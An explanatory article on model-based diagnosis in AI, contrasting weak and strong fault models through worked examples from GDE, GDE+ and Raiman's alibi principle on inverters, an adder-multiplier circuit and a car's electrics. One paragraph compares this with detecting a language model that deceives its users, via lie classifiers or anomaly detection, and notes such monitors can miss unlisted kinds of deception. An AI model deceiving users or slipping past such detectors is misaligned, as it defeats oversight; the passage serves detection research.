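# Weak fault models, strong fault models and detecting faults nobody anticipated

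## Diagnosis by comparing a device with a model of it

Model-based diagnosis looks for faults in a device by comparing its behavior with a description of how it should behave. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the method during the 1980s, mostly on digital circuits. A program uses the description to predict a set of measurements, then looks for the parts whose failure would explain any mismatch.

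A weak fault model describes only correct behavior. A strong fault model also describes how failed parts behave, usually by listing known faults. Weak models can detect faults that nobody foresaw, but they also allow implausible explanations. Strong models eliminate many of those explanations, but they can miss a fault that is not on the list or even rule out the part that has it. Collins (1994), in a doctoral thesis on unanticipated failures, wrote that earlier approaches either depended on explicit fault models or tended to produce unintuitive results.

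### What lists of symptoms left out

Earlier diagnostic programs worked from experience. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) described them as collections of rules of thumb and statistical intuitions from human experts, such as "when the system misbehaves like this, these components are to blame in 90% of cases". His example was MYCIN, a medical program. A program that reasons from first principles has only the design of the device and some observations, and must infer everything else from those.

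Rules of thumb carry hidden assumptions. *Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) illustrates this with the rule that a car's battery cannot be flat if the lights are on. The rule comes from experience with cars that have one battery, but it doesn't state that condition. In a car with two, the lights may run off one battery while the starter depends on the other, so someone following the rule could miss a flat starter battery.

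The other weakness is coverage. Struss points out that even for a moderately complex system, nobody can expect to have met every possible fault in practice, let alone every combination of faults. A new car model has no fault history, and its owner will not wait a year for the workshop to learn its faults. Nobody wants to wait for failures to accumulate in airplanes and nuclear power plants either.

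A model of the design was attractive because it is available before the first failure. De Kleer and Williams (1987) concluded in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* that a modeler need only specify how the parts behave when they work, and that "explicit fault models are not needed."

### The vocabulary, on one inverter

An inverter is a logic gate with one input and one output. It turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and is one of the smallest devices that can show how the method works.

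A *component* is a part of the device that the model treats as one unit, which can work or fail. The modeler chooses where to draw the boundaries. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, note that the same digital device can be described as chips joined by wires or as logic gates joined by conducting paths, and that the two descriptions lead to different suspects. Here the only component is the inverter, named I.

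The *system description* is the set of logical sentences that state how components behave and how they connect. Its central device is the abnormality predicate, which Reiter borrowed from John McCarthy's work on common-sense reasoning: AB(c) means that component c is not working as designed. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, write a single sentence that covers every inverter. Applied to I, it comes to

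¬AB(I) → (out(I,t) = 1 ↔ in(I,t) = 0)

The sign ¬ means "not", → means "implies" and ↔ means "exactly when". So if I is not abnormal, at any time t its output is 1 exactly when its input is 0. Every signal is either 0 or 1, so an input of 1 must give an output of 0.

An *observation* is also a set of sentences. Suppose someone feeds the inverter a 0 and measures a 0 at the output. Assume ¬AB(I), that the inverter works. The description then yields an output of 1, which contradicts the measurement. A *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations, and here the set containing just I is a conflict. (Once a model includes specific ways of failing, the word covers any combination of them that the observations rule out.)

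A *diagnosis* labels every component "working" or "failed", consistently with the description and the observations. The inverter with input 0 and output 0 has only one diagnosis, AB(I). Larger devices have larger conflicts, and we know only that at least one component in each conflict has failed. A diagnosis must therefore label at least one component in every conflict as failed.

A device with n components has 2ⁿ possible assignments of working and failed, so most methods concentrate on the *minimal diagnoses*. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller subset of its failed components is also a diagnosis. Reiter reserved the word "diagnosis" for these because he held that nobody should suspect more parts than the evidence requires. De Kleer and colleagues separated the two terms because of fault models. If a failed component may do anything, adding another failure to a diagnosis always gives another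 diagnosis, so the minimal diagnoses determine all the others. But if the model restricts what failed components do, adding a failure may contradict the observations.

The logical notation lets researchers prove things about the method, but Struss says that practical models almost never take this form. A model only needs to provide some way to tell whether it contradicts the measurements.

### Detecting, locating and identifying a fault

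Struss distinguishes three tasks. Fault detection is finding out that a device has failed, fault localization is finding out which component failed, and fault identification is finding out how it failed.

Detection means checking whether the observations contradict the assumption that every component works. This requires only a model of correct behavior, but it assumes that the design is sound, so that a device with no broken parts does what its owner wants. A fault can also escape detection because the current input does not expose it. For example, an inverter stuck at 1 gives the right output while its input is 0. De Kleer and Williams explicitly allow for a faulty component to behave correctly at the moment of measurement.

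In a device with one component, detecting a fault also locates it, but identifying the fault takes more information. If the inverter outputs 0 when its input is 0, its output might be stuck at 0 or shorted to its input. Changing the input to 1 distinguishes the two faults, because a stuck output stays at 0 and a shorted one rises to 1. A program can identify the fault this way only if someone has given it descriptions of both faults.

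How precisely a fault must be identified depends on the response to it. A workshop that replaces broken parts only needs to locate them. In Struss's example, a diagnostic system on board a moving vehicle has to distinguish faults by how dangerous they are, because it has to choose a recovery action.

### What a failed component is allowed to do

The sentence for the inverter has the weak form, "¬AB(x) implies correct behavior". *Solving Strong-Fault Diagnostic Models by Model Relaxation* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2009) defines a weak model as one in which conclusions follow only from a component being healthy, and a strong model as one that also has sentences in which conclusions follow from a component's failure.

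The weak form leaves a failed part unrestricted because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. If AB(I) is true, the "if" part, ¬AB(I), is false, so the sentence holds for any input and output. The inverter can output 0 or 1, or switch between them from one moment to the next. No measurement can contradict AB(I), so no measurement can prove that the inverter works. De Kleer and Williams openly accepted this and presumed that the values at a faulty component carry no information.

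Reiter had already written down the strong form as an option:

TYPE(x) ∧ AB(x) → FAULT₁(x) ∨ … ∨ FAULTₙ(x)

(∧ is "and", ∨ is "or".) An abnormal component of this type must have one of the n listed faults. He attached the condition that the modeler knows all the ways in which such a component can fail, and a great deal hangs on it. De Kleer and colleagues give an inverter two possible faults:

INVERTER(x) ∧ AB(x) → SA0(x) ∨ SHORT(x)

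SA0 means "stuck at 0". Under two further axioms, an inverter that is stuck at 0 always outputs 0, and a shorted one passes its input through unchanged. With one inverter and one measurement, there are only four cases, and the conclusions follow directly from the axioms.

| Input | Output | Weak model | Strong model with these two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (correct) | working or failed | working |
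| 0 | 0 (wrong) | failed | failed: stuck at 0 or shorted |
| 1 | 0 (correct) | working or failed | working, or stuck at 0 |
| 1 | 1 (wrong) | failed | failed: shorted |

The top row contains an exoneration, a proof from the observations that a component works. Both listed faults would make the inverter output 0 when its input is 0. The output was 1, so neither fault is present, and because the model allows no other faults, the inverter cannot be abnormal.

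Now suppose that the inverter is stuck at 1, a fault that is not on the list. If the input is 0, it outputs 1, and the strong model implies that the broken inverter works. If the input is 1, the diagnosis is "shorted", which identifies the broken component but names the wrong fault. No assignment is consistent with both measurements, so combining them gives no diagnosis. This warns the user that something is missing from the model, but only after the second measurement. The weak model gives vague diagnoses that are never wrong, in this case "working or failed" after the first test and "failed" after the second.

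The omission is easy to make, even for an inverter, the simplest kind of gate. Later in the same paper, de Kleer and colleagues give another set of inverter axioms, from a program called Sherlock, in which the specific faults are stuck at 1 and stuck at 0, with no short. Both sets are illustrations, not surveys of how real gates fail.

Lists of faults also have to be updated. *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* (Poole, 1989) gives the example of a battery that should supply between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. A flat one supplies between 0.3 and 1.2 volts and a shorted one supplies none. The model can support conclusions about specific faults only if it includes an axiom that every battery is fine, flat or shorted. The modeler then discovers that somebody has been fitting small batteries, which supply between 0.5 and 0.8 volts. Under the existing axioms, a small battery at 0.6 volts is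 flat. To add the new fault, the modeler has to rewrite the axiom that lists the possibilities and every axiom used to draw conclusions from a voltage in that range.

Adding fault modes also increases the number of possible combinations. Feldman and colleagues count 2ⁿ candidate assignments for n components in a weak model, and (m + 1)ⁿ when each component can be working or in any of m fault modes. Ten components have 1,024 possible assignments in a weak model and 59,049 if each has two fault modes.

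A strong model does not have to list the ways a component can fail. De Kleer and colleagues describe an approach by Olivier Raiman that replaces the weak implication with an equivalence: a component is normal exactly when its output is correct. A correct output then shows that the component is normal, without specifying how it might fail. Poole observes that diagnosis researchers have used "normal" to mean either that a component always works correctly or that it gave the correct answer in the case at hand. Raiman's equivalence uses the second sense. An inverter stuck at 1 therefore counts as normal whenever its input is 0, but this does not help predict what it will do next.

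### The works of 1982 to 1990

Researchers argued about fault models from early on. Davis and colleagues (1982), in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, criticized existing troubleshooting methods for having a hidden fault model built into them, and argued for models that are explicit, separate from the procedure and open to retraction. Davis (1984), in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*, proposed starting with restrictive assumptions about what can go wrong and relaxing them step by step to cover more kinds of fault. His program tested a suspected component by dropping the rule that relates its inputs to its outputs, then checking whether the rules for the rest of the device were consistent with the measurements. This method, which Hamscher and Davis call constraint suspension, needs no list of the ways a component can misbehave.

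Reiter's theory and de Kleer and Williams's paper appeared back to back in a 1987 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Reiter supplied the logical definitions, and de Kleer and Williams presented the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program that diagnoses any number of simultaneous faults using only models of correct behavior.

Two repairs to GDE followed in 1989. Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, added fault models so that the program, now GDE+, could prove components correct and rule out implausible hypotheses. De Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, presented Sherlock, which combines known fault modes with probabilities and includes an unknown mode that predicts nothing. A year later, Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl (1990), in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault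 Models*, proposed stating what can never happen instead of listing faults. Also in 1990, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter worked out how restrictions on failed components affect the notion of a minimal diagnosis.

### The same choice for neural networks

The same choice arises with neural networks. A network learns its behavior from examples, so no design document states what each internal part is for, and a description of normal processing has to come from a sample of inputs on which people trust the network. To detect a language model deceiving its users, one can collect examples of it lying and train a classifier on its internal activity, which resembles a strong fault model with deception as the listed fault. One can instead record the activity on trusted inputs and flag departures from it, as in mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that the network produces for unusual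 reasons. Nobody can list every way a model might deceive, and a classifier that has learned one kind of lie might miss another, much as the two-fault model missed the inverter stuck at 1. Both kinds of detector give scores, whereas the diagnostic programs gave proofs, and an input can look unusual merely because it is new. The similarity to circuit diagnosis suggests which mistakes to look for in these detectors, but only tests on actual networks can show whether they make them.

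## An adder and multiplier circuit: diagnosis from correct behavior alone

De Kleer and Williams explained the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) on a circuit in which three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, feed two adders, A1 and A2. The circuit has five inputs, A to E, and two outputs, F and G. Wires X, Y and Z connect the multipliers to the adders. A technician sets the inputs to A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

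| Component | Correct behavior | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

The technician measures F = 10, which is 2 too low, and G = 12, which is correct, but has not measured X, Y or Z. The middle column contains all the program's information about the components, and none of it describes how an adder or a multiplier breaks.

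### Two conflicts, one of them from a correct output

The prediction F = 12 assumes that M1 and M2 each output 6 and that A1 adds them correctly. Since F is 10, these three components cannot all be working, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict. It is minimal because any two of the three could be working. For example, if A1 and M2 work, M1 could have output 4.

G has the value that the design calls for, so it is tempting to conclude that A2, M2 and M3 are fine. GDE does not draw that conclusion. When two ways of working out a value agree, de Kleer and Williams count it as no information, because a faulty component may happen to give the right answer on the present inputs. But G = 12 also clashes with another prediction, one that starts from the wrong output F:

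- If M1 works, X = 6.
- If A1 works as well, Y = 10 − 6 = 4.
- If M3 works, Z = 6.
- If A2 works as well, G = 4 + 6 = 10.

G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. M2 is not in it because the calculation worked backward through A1, finding Y from F instead of from M2's inputs. A real adder only produces its output from its inputs, but the equation F = X + Y constrains the three values in either direction.

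GDE finds such clashes with an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a kind of database that stores each predicted value together with the smallest sets of components that must work for the value to follow. After both measurements, it holds these values for the three inner wires:

| Wire | Value | Follows if these work |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | M1 |
| X | 4 | A1 and M2, or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y | 6 | M2, or A2 and M3 |
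| Y | 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z | 6 | M3, or A2 and M2 |
| Z | 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

A wire has only one value, so if two derivations give it different values, all the components they assume to be working form a conflict. Deriving X = 6 assumes that M1 works, and deriving X = 4 assumes that A1 and M2 work, which gives {A1, M1, M2} again. The other clashes in the table produce only the same two conflicts or larger sets that contain one of them.

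### From conflicts to diagnoses

De Kleer and Williams build the minimal diagnoses, which they call minimal candidates, one conflict at a time. Before any measurement, the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, which means nothing has failed. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules that out, so the program replaces the empty set with the smallest sets that include a member of the conflict, which are {A1}, {M1} and {M2}.

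The next conflict is {A1, A2, M1, M3}. The sets {A1} and {M1} each contain a member of it, so they stay. {M2} does not, so the program extends it with each member of the conflict, giving {A1, M2}, {A2, M2}, {M1, M2} and {M2, M3}. It then drops {A1, M2} and {M1, M2}, since A1 or M1 alone is enough. Four minimal diagnoses remain, and each corresponds to a specific account of the values on the inner wires.

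| Minimal diagnosis | X, Y, Z | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 6, 6, 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| {M1} | 4, 6, 6 | M1 puts out 4 |
| {A2, M2} | 6, 4, 6 | M2 puts out 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |
| {M2, M3} | 6, 4, 8 | M2 is too low by 2 and M3 too high by 2, so the errors cancel in G |

A fault in M2 alone cannot explain both outputs. A low Y would explain F, but it would also lower G to 10. Only a further error, in M3 or A2, could bring G back to 12.

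Reiter proved the general rule behind this procedure, which is that the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set shares at least one member with every conflict. Every diagnosis must be a hitting set. In a weak model, every hitting set is also a diagnosis, because only the components labeled "working" can contradict the measurements, and they do so only when they include a whole conflict. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still gives this rule as one of two important links between conflicts and diagnoses.

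Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that Reiter's published algorithm for computing hitting sets could miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and they supplied a corrected version. The error matters because a missed diagnosis may be the true one.

Earlier model-based programs avoided much of this work by assuming that only one component had failed. The failed component must then belong to every conflict, so the program only needs to intersect the conflicts. Here the intersection is {A1, M1}, which leaves out M2 and M3 even if both have failed.

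### Why the derivation needs no fault model

The derivation used no facts about broken multipliers. M1 is suspect because the measurement of F contradicts the assumption that M1, M2 and A1 all work correctly. A burnt transistor, a manufacturing defect or a type of damage no engineer has seen would produce the same conflict if it produced the same values of F and G.

The program can even work out what the broken component did. If M1 is the only failure, it must have output 4, because M2 output 6 and A1 correctly added the two values to get 10. Reiter proved more generally that in a minimal diagnosis, the failure of the faulty components follows logically from the assumption that all the others work.

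Fault detection checks only the assumption that every component works. A fault model describes only what a component does if it has failed, so adding fault models, even mistaken ones, cannot change which measurements lead the program to detect a fault.

Fault models do help in locating and identifying the fault. M1 should have put out 6, which is 110 in binary. If the output line for the middle digit is stuck at 0, M1 puts out 100, or 4, which fits the measurements. A1 should have put out 12, or 1100, but the measured value is 10, or 1010. No single stuck output line turns 1100 into 1010, because one digit has to change from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. So if the fault model allows only a single stuck output line, the program identifies M1's fault and rules out A1 as a single-fault suspect.

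But A1 could instead have a stuck line at one of its inputs. It would then read one 6 (110) as 4 (100) and output 10. The program would have wrongly ruled out A1 if it used the list of output faults. Without the list, both A1 and M1 would have remained candidates, and the technician would have had to measure X.

Fault models do help in choosing which test to run. Struss describes a design-stage analysis for determining whether the available sensors would reveal a given fault, and on which inputs. For example, M1's stuck output line makes no difference when A and C are both 2, because the correct product, 100 in binary, already has a 0 in that place. Someone who knows about the fault can choose inputs whose correct product has a 1 there.

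### What has to be true for this to work

GDE assumes that the specification is correct. De Kleer and Williams point out that troubleshooting and scientific theory formation both start from a mismatch between a model and a thing. A troubleshooter presumes that the thing is at fault, whereas a scientist blames the model. The mismatch alone doesn't show which is right. If the drawing shows M1 multiplying A by C, but the manufacturer deliberately connected it to two other inputs, GDE will report a fault in a healthy circuit. Struss adds that even carefully designed devices can violate this assumption. The tolerances of a circuit's parts may permit unwanted behavior that is rare only because the parts' deviations seldom combine to produce it.

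To be detected, the fault also has to change a value the technician measures. If M2 puts out 4 and M3 puts out 8, someone who measures only G sees 12 and finds nothing wrong. "Nothing has failed" is then consistent with everything known, so by Reiter's definition it is the only diagnosis. Measuring F would expose the fault.

A less obvious condition is that a faulty component must behave the same way throughout the measurements. The equation for the inverter in the previous section included a time t, but the equations for this circuit do not. De Kleer and Williams presume that a value, once measured, stays the same, and they say that this rules out components that change their behavior spontaneously. Suppose that M2 is loose. It puts out 4 while the technician measures F and 6 a minute later, when the technician measures G. The readings are F = 10 and G = 12, as in the example, and the true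 diagnosis is {M2}, which GDE has eliminated. So a program without any fault models can still eliminate the true diagnosis, because assuming steady behavior restricts how components can fail. De Kleer, in *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults*, observes that almost all approaches to model-based diagnosis make this assumption, and extends them to intermittent faults.

Finally, the program has to find the contradictions. A program that calculates only forward, from inputs to outputs, would find that F should be 12 but miss the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so it would still list {M2} as a diagnosis. This error is mild because, as De Kleer and Williams note, incomplete inference leaves too many candidates but never eliminates one by mistake. If M2 and M3 have both failed, that pair remains a candidate, although a technician who reads only the minimal diagnoses will see M2 alone.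 The problem can be much worse in other devices. Struss warns that passing values from component to component, as GDE does, may derive nothing in resistor circuits or hydraulic systems, which need stronger methods of checking consistency.

Even when all of this holds, GDE can attribute a fault only to components in its model. The circuit's model leaves out the wires, so GDE would attribute a fault in a wire to a multiplier or an adder.

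### Why any larger set of failures is also a diagnosis

{A1} is a diagnosis of the circuit, and so are {A1, M3} and {A1, A2, M1, M2, M3}, in which every component has failed. Adding components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, so the four minimal diagnoses determine all the others.

De Kleer and colleagues worked out when the property holds. They rewrite every sentence of the system description and the observations as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The sentence for an adder becomes

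AB(x) ∨ ¬ADDER(x) ∨ out(x) = in1(x) + in2(x)

Written as a clause, the rule for an adder says that x is abnormal, or x is not an adder, or x's output is the sum of its inputs. A system is called *ignorant of abnormal behavior* if AB, the predicate for "abnormal", never has a "not" in front of it in any of the system's clauses. The clauses for the circuit's five components all meet this condition. A fault model does not, because "if x is abnormal, then x is stuck or shorted" becomes "x is *not* abnormal, or x is stuck, or x is shorted".

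Their theorem is that in a system ignorant of abnormal behavior, every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis. They prove it using conflicts, but it can also be proved directly. For any diagnosis, some set of wire values makes every clause true. Relabeling one more component, say M3, from working to failed while keeping the same wire values changes only AB(M3), from false to true. Clauses that don't mention AB(M3) stay true. The others contain it without a "not", as one of the alternatives in an "or" statement, so making it true cannot make them false. Every clause is therefore still true, and the larger set is a diagnosis. Repeating this step adds any number of further failures.

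The condition also applies to observations. If a technician sees a burn mark on M3 and adds AB(M3), the theorem still applies. But if the technician takes A2 out, tests it thoroughly and adds ¬AB(A2), the "not" violates the condition, and no diagnosis can then include A2.

A small example shows how a fault model breaks the property. De Kleer and colleagues connect two inverters, I1 and I2, in a row, with an input of 0 and an output of 1. Two working inverters would output 0, so at least one has failed. In a weak model, the failed set can be {I1}, {I2} or both. The two-fault model from the previous section adds that a failed inverter is either stuck at 0 or shorted. If I2 has failed, it must be shorted, because an inverter stuck at 0 could not output a 1. I2 must therefore have received a 1 from I1. That is the correct output for I1's input of 0, and neither fault would produce it, so I1 has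 not failed. Under this model, either inverter may have failed, but not both.

### Twenty-seven of thirty-two

Each of the five components either works or has failed, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. A conflict with k members rules out the assignments in which all of them work, which is one in every 2ᵏ. The two measurements together give two conflicts: {A1, M1, M2}, which eliminates 4 assignments, and {A1, A2, M1, M3}, which eliminates 2. Both eliminate the assignment in which nothing has failed, so together they eliminate 5 and leave 27.

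The five assignments ruled out are no failure, A2 failing alone, M3 failing alone, A2 and M3 failing together, and M2 failing alone. Measuring F ruled out the first four, so measuring G ruled out only the last. The formula also shows why long chains of reasoning rule out few assignments in a weak model. Each additional component that a prediction depends on halves the number of assignments that a contradiction can rule out.

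More measurements help less than one might hope. De Kleer and Williams recommend measuring X next, since it is the only measurement that can separate A1 from M1, the two single-fault diagnoses. If X is 4, M1 has certainly failed and the minimal diagnosis is {M1}. A technician might stop there. But 16 assignments are still consistent, one for every combination of working and failed among the other four components, so GDE has proved nothing about whether those four work.

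No measurement can clear any of the other four components either, just as none could clear the single inverter. By the superset theorem, the diagnosis that all five components have failed always stays on the list. By logic alone, that diagnosis is as acceptable as the failure of one adder. GDE therefore prefers more probable diagnoses, based on how often each component fails.

### The alibi principle

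Olivier Raiman built his diagnostic system, TRIAL, on the idea that a failed component is failing now, which is about the least one can say about a failure. He called this the alibi principle. It is the equivalence from the previous section, that a component is normal exactly when its output is correct.

De Kleer and colleagues illustrate this with the two inverters again, this time with an input of 0 and the correct output of 0. In a weak model, all four combinations of working and failed inverters are possible. Under the two-way rule, if only I1 had failed, it would output a 0 instead of a 1, and I2 would turn that into a 1. The observed output is 0, so I1 cannot be the only failure. The same reasoning rules out a failure of I2 alone. Either both inverters work, or both have failed and their errors cancel.

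Applying the two-way rule to the adders and multipliers makes the correct value of G useful for diagnosis. If M2 and M3 work, then Y and Z are both 6, so A2 has given the correct sum and, by the rule, is working. Likewise, if A2 and M2 work, Z must be 12 − 6 = 6, so M3 is working. If A2 and M3 work, so does M2. It is therefore impossible that exactly one of A2, M2 and M3 has failed, because a single error would have made G wrong. Two or three of them could still have failed if their errors cancelled.

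Nine of the 27 surviving assignments have exactly one failure among A2, M2 and M3. Any of these three components could be the one that failed, and for each there are three ways to explain F: A1 also failed, M1 also failed, or both did. Removing these nine assignments leaves 18, each of which has wire values that fit.

| Failed components | Possible assignments | Consistent in the weak model | Consistent under the alibi principle |
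|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **32** | **27** | **18** |

Most of the gain is among the double failures, where it is most useful. Only three of the nine remain, {A1, M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. If the technician then measures X and finds a 4, the difference is even larger, with 5 assignments remaining under the alibi principle and 16 in the weak model. The minimal diagnoses after the original two measurements are the same four as before.

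The minimal diagnoses no longer determine the others, however. {A1} is a diagnosis and {A1, A2} is not, but {A1, A2, M3} is, because a wrong Z and a wrong addition can still produce 12. The superset theorem does not apply because the two-way rule includes the clause "not abnormal, or the output is wrong", which constrains abnormal behavior. De Kleer and colleagues propose describing the full set with *kernel diagnoses* instead. A kernel diagnosis fixes the status of as few components as possible, such that the others can have any status. For example, "A2 and M2 have failed" is a kernel diagnosis here, because A1, M1 and M3 can each be working or failed. The circuit needs six kernel diagnoses under the two-way rule, compared with four under the weak model.

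The bottom rows of the table show that the principle does little to rule out large failures. All five components can still have failed at once, each putting out a wrong number, with the circuit's final outputs happening to be 10 and 12. Every alibi depends on other components working, so in this circuit the principle can't prove unconditionally that any component works.

### What the principle gives up when a fault is dormant

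De Kleer and Williams had considered using the same assumption in GDE to estimate which values a measurement was likely to show. They rejected it because a broken component may still give correct outputs on the current inputs.

Suppose A1 has failed and A2 has jammed, so that A2 outputs 12 whatever it receives, which happens to be correct for the present inputs. The weak model keeps {A1, A2} among its 27 diagnoses, but the alibi principle rules out that pair. The technician therefore replaces only A1, sees that both outputs are now correct, and returns the circuit to service with a jammed adder in it. By Raiman's definition no error has occurred, because A2 was behaving normally. But the person who sent the circuit in for repair presumably wanted to know whether it would work tomorrow. Struss mentions diagnosis that aims to schedule maintenance before a failure occurs, and a definition of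 "normal" that covers only the present inputs is wrong for that purpose.

Combining tests carelessly does more damage. Before replacing anything, the technician sets all five inputs to 1. G should then be 2, but the jammed adder puts out 12 again. In the weak model, the true pair {A1, A2} satisfies all the conflicts from both tests. Under the two-way rule, the first test has already excluded that pair if "abnormal" has to mean the same thing in both tests, and A1 alone cannot explain the new value of G. Every remaining diagnosis includes at least one multiplier, although all three multipliers work.

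De Kleer and colleagues therefore use the two-way rule only for a single set of inputs. In the 1992 journal version of their paper, they list several meanings researchers have given to "abnormal". One of them repairs this case by counting a component as abnormal only if it violates its model at *some* known observation time. A2 then counts as normal after the first test, and as abnormal for both tests once the second has caught it. Another proposal keeps GDE's one-way rule and adds that a component's output must depend only on its inputs, even when the component is broken. A component that behaves correctly on every possible input then cannot be abnormal. To show that A2 is normal by that rule, the technician would have to try every pair of numbers it can add.

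## A car's lights and starter: two ways to rule out impossible diagnoses

A weak model allows a broken adder to output any number, which does little harm because a broken adder really might. Physical laws limit other components more tightly. A lamp without power stays dark, whether it is sound or burnt out. But a description of correct behavior covers only sound lamps, so a program that relies on it will accept a diagnosis in which a burnt-out lamp shines without power. Struss shows the consequences in a car's electrical system, an example he adapted from the paper in which he and Dressler introduced GDE+.

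### Four conflicts from three observations

A battery powers a starter, the rear lights and the head lights in parallel. Wire1 and Wire2 connect the battery to the starter, Wire3 and Wire4 connect the starter to the rear lights, and Wire5 and Wire6 connect the rear lights to the head lights. The circuit has ten components, counting each set of lights as one. When the driver switches everything on, the head lights shine, but the starter doesn't turn and the rear lights are dark.

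The model describes only correct behavior. A working battery supplies voltage, and a working wire passes it on. A working lamp shines exactly when it has voltage, and a working starter turns exactly when it has voltage. These rules conflict with the observations in four ways.

| Conflict | Components that cannot all be working | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | battery, Wire1, Wire2, starter | The starter would turn |
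| 2 | battery, Wire1, Wire2, Wire3, Wire4, rear lights | The rear lights would shine |
| 3 | head lights, Wire5, Wire6, rear lights | The head lights shine, so they have voltage, and the rear lights would have it too |
| 4 | head lights, Wire5, Wire6, Wire3, Wire4, starter | The same voltage would reach the starter |

Finding conflicts 3 and 4 requires reasoning backward from an effect, the light, to its cause. As Struss remarks, a program that calculates only forward would miss them. It would then accept a dead battery as the only fault, even though the head lights are on. In lecture slides from the German university FH Wedel, Iwanowski describes the same error in a circuit with a battery and three lamps. A program that applies a rule only when it already has the values in the rule's "if" part never computes a voltage in this circuit, so it accepts a dead battery and three good lamps as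 a diagnosis.

### Twenty-two minimal diagnoses

No component belongs to all four conflicts, so at least two components must have failed. The minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and they come in four forms.

| Failed components | Number of minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|
| One of battery, Wire1, Wire2, and one of head lights, Wire5, Wire6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| One of battery, Wire1, Wire2, and one of Wire3, Wire4, and the rear lights | 3 × 2 = 6 |
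| One of head lights, Wire5, Wire6, and one of Wire3, Wire4, and the starter | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Rear lights and starter | 1 |
| **Total** | **22** |

Any car owner would pick the last one. Struss counts 21 others. One is {battery, head lights}, in which a dead battery explains the starter and the rear lights, and the head lights are broken in a way that makes them shine without power. The model allows this because its rule for lamps covers only lamps that work.

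Preferring diagnoses with fewer failures doesn't remove the absurd pair, {battery, head lights}, because the sensible pair, {rear lights, starter}, also has two failures. Ranking diagnoses by how often parts fail could even put the absurd pair first. If batteries go flat more often than starters break, and head lights burn out as often as rear lights, the absurd pair has the higher prior probability.

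Raiman's alibi principle, which counts a component as failed only if it is misbehaving now, doesn't help here either. A lamp that shines without voltage is misbehaving, so it counts as failed. The principle doesn't require the misbehavior to be physically possible.

### Physical negation: listing the ways to fail

Struss and Dressler wanted their program to check whether the failure of a suspected component would really explain what the technician saw. GDE uses contradictions between correct behavior and the observations. GDE+ also uses contradictions between faulty behavior and the observations, with an extended version of the same truth maintenance system to keep track of them. The modeler attaches a description to each known fault of a component and adds the axiom of physical negation, which has the form that Reiter had offered as an option:

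AB(c) → fault₁(c) ∨ … ∨ faultₙ(c)

The name reflects the idea that "not working" has a narrower meaning for a physical object than in logic, where negating correct behavior allows any other behavior.

For the head lights, one fault mode is enough. Broken lights, in Struss's phrase, are "never lit". The proof that the head lights work takes four lines:

1. AB(head lights) → broken(head lights), by physical negation.
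2. broken(head lights) → dark(head lights), by the fault model.
3. The head lights are not dark, by observation, so they are not broken.
4. Therefore ¬AB(head lights): they work.

This is an exoneration that doesn't depend on the state of any other component. GDE+ can also clear a component conditionally, by ruling out its fault modes under assumptions about its neighbors.

Struss doesn't write out the other fault models, but simple ones are enough. Suppose a failed battery supplies no voltage, a failed wire is open and carries no current, and a failed starter never turns. The head lights work and shine, so current is flowing through them. That current must also pass through Wire5 and Wire6, so neither is open. It can only reach those wires from the battery through Wires 1 to 4, so they are good too. The battery must be working because it is the only source of power in the model.

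That clears eight components. Only the starter is left in conflict 1 and only the rear lights in conflict 3, so the starter and the rear lights have failed. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten components as working or failed, one remains, compared with 886 under the model of correct behavior alone.

In the process, the program has derived the mechanic's rule that a battery cannot be flat if the lights are on. Because it derived the rule from the circuit diagram, it would not apply the rule to a car with two batteries.

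### A short circuit that clears the wrong parts

Struss gives a case in which this argument fails. Suppose Wire1 is open, so the starter and the rear lights have no power. Wire5 has broken too, but the end that leads to the head lights is touching a live lead from the power source, so the head lights shine. The starter and the rear lights would work if they had power, so the true diagnosis is {Wire1, Wire5}.

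GDE+ reasons exactly as before when "open" is the only fault mode for a wire. It concludes that both wires are working and that the rear lights and the starter are faulty. This diagnosis, the only one it produces, misses every actual fault and includes two working parts.

The mechanic now replaces the rear lights and the starter. The observations stay the same, so the program blames the new parts. If the mechanic then uses a voltmeter and finds no voltage across the starter, the reading contradicts the proof that the battery, Wire1 and Wire2 all work. No diagnosis remains, so the mechanic learns that the model is incomplete. As with the inverter stuck at 1, a second measurement shows that the list of faults is incomplete, but a program's first answer gives no sign that one is needed.

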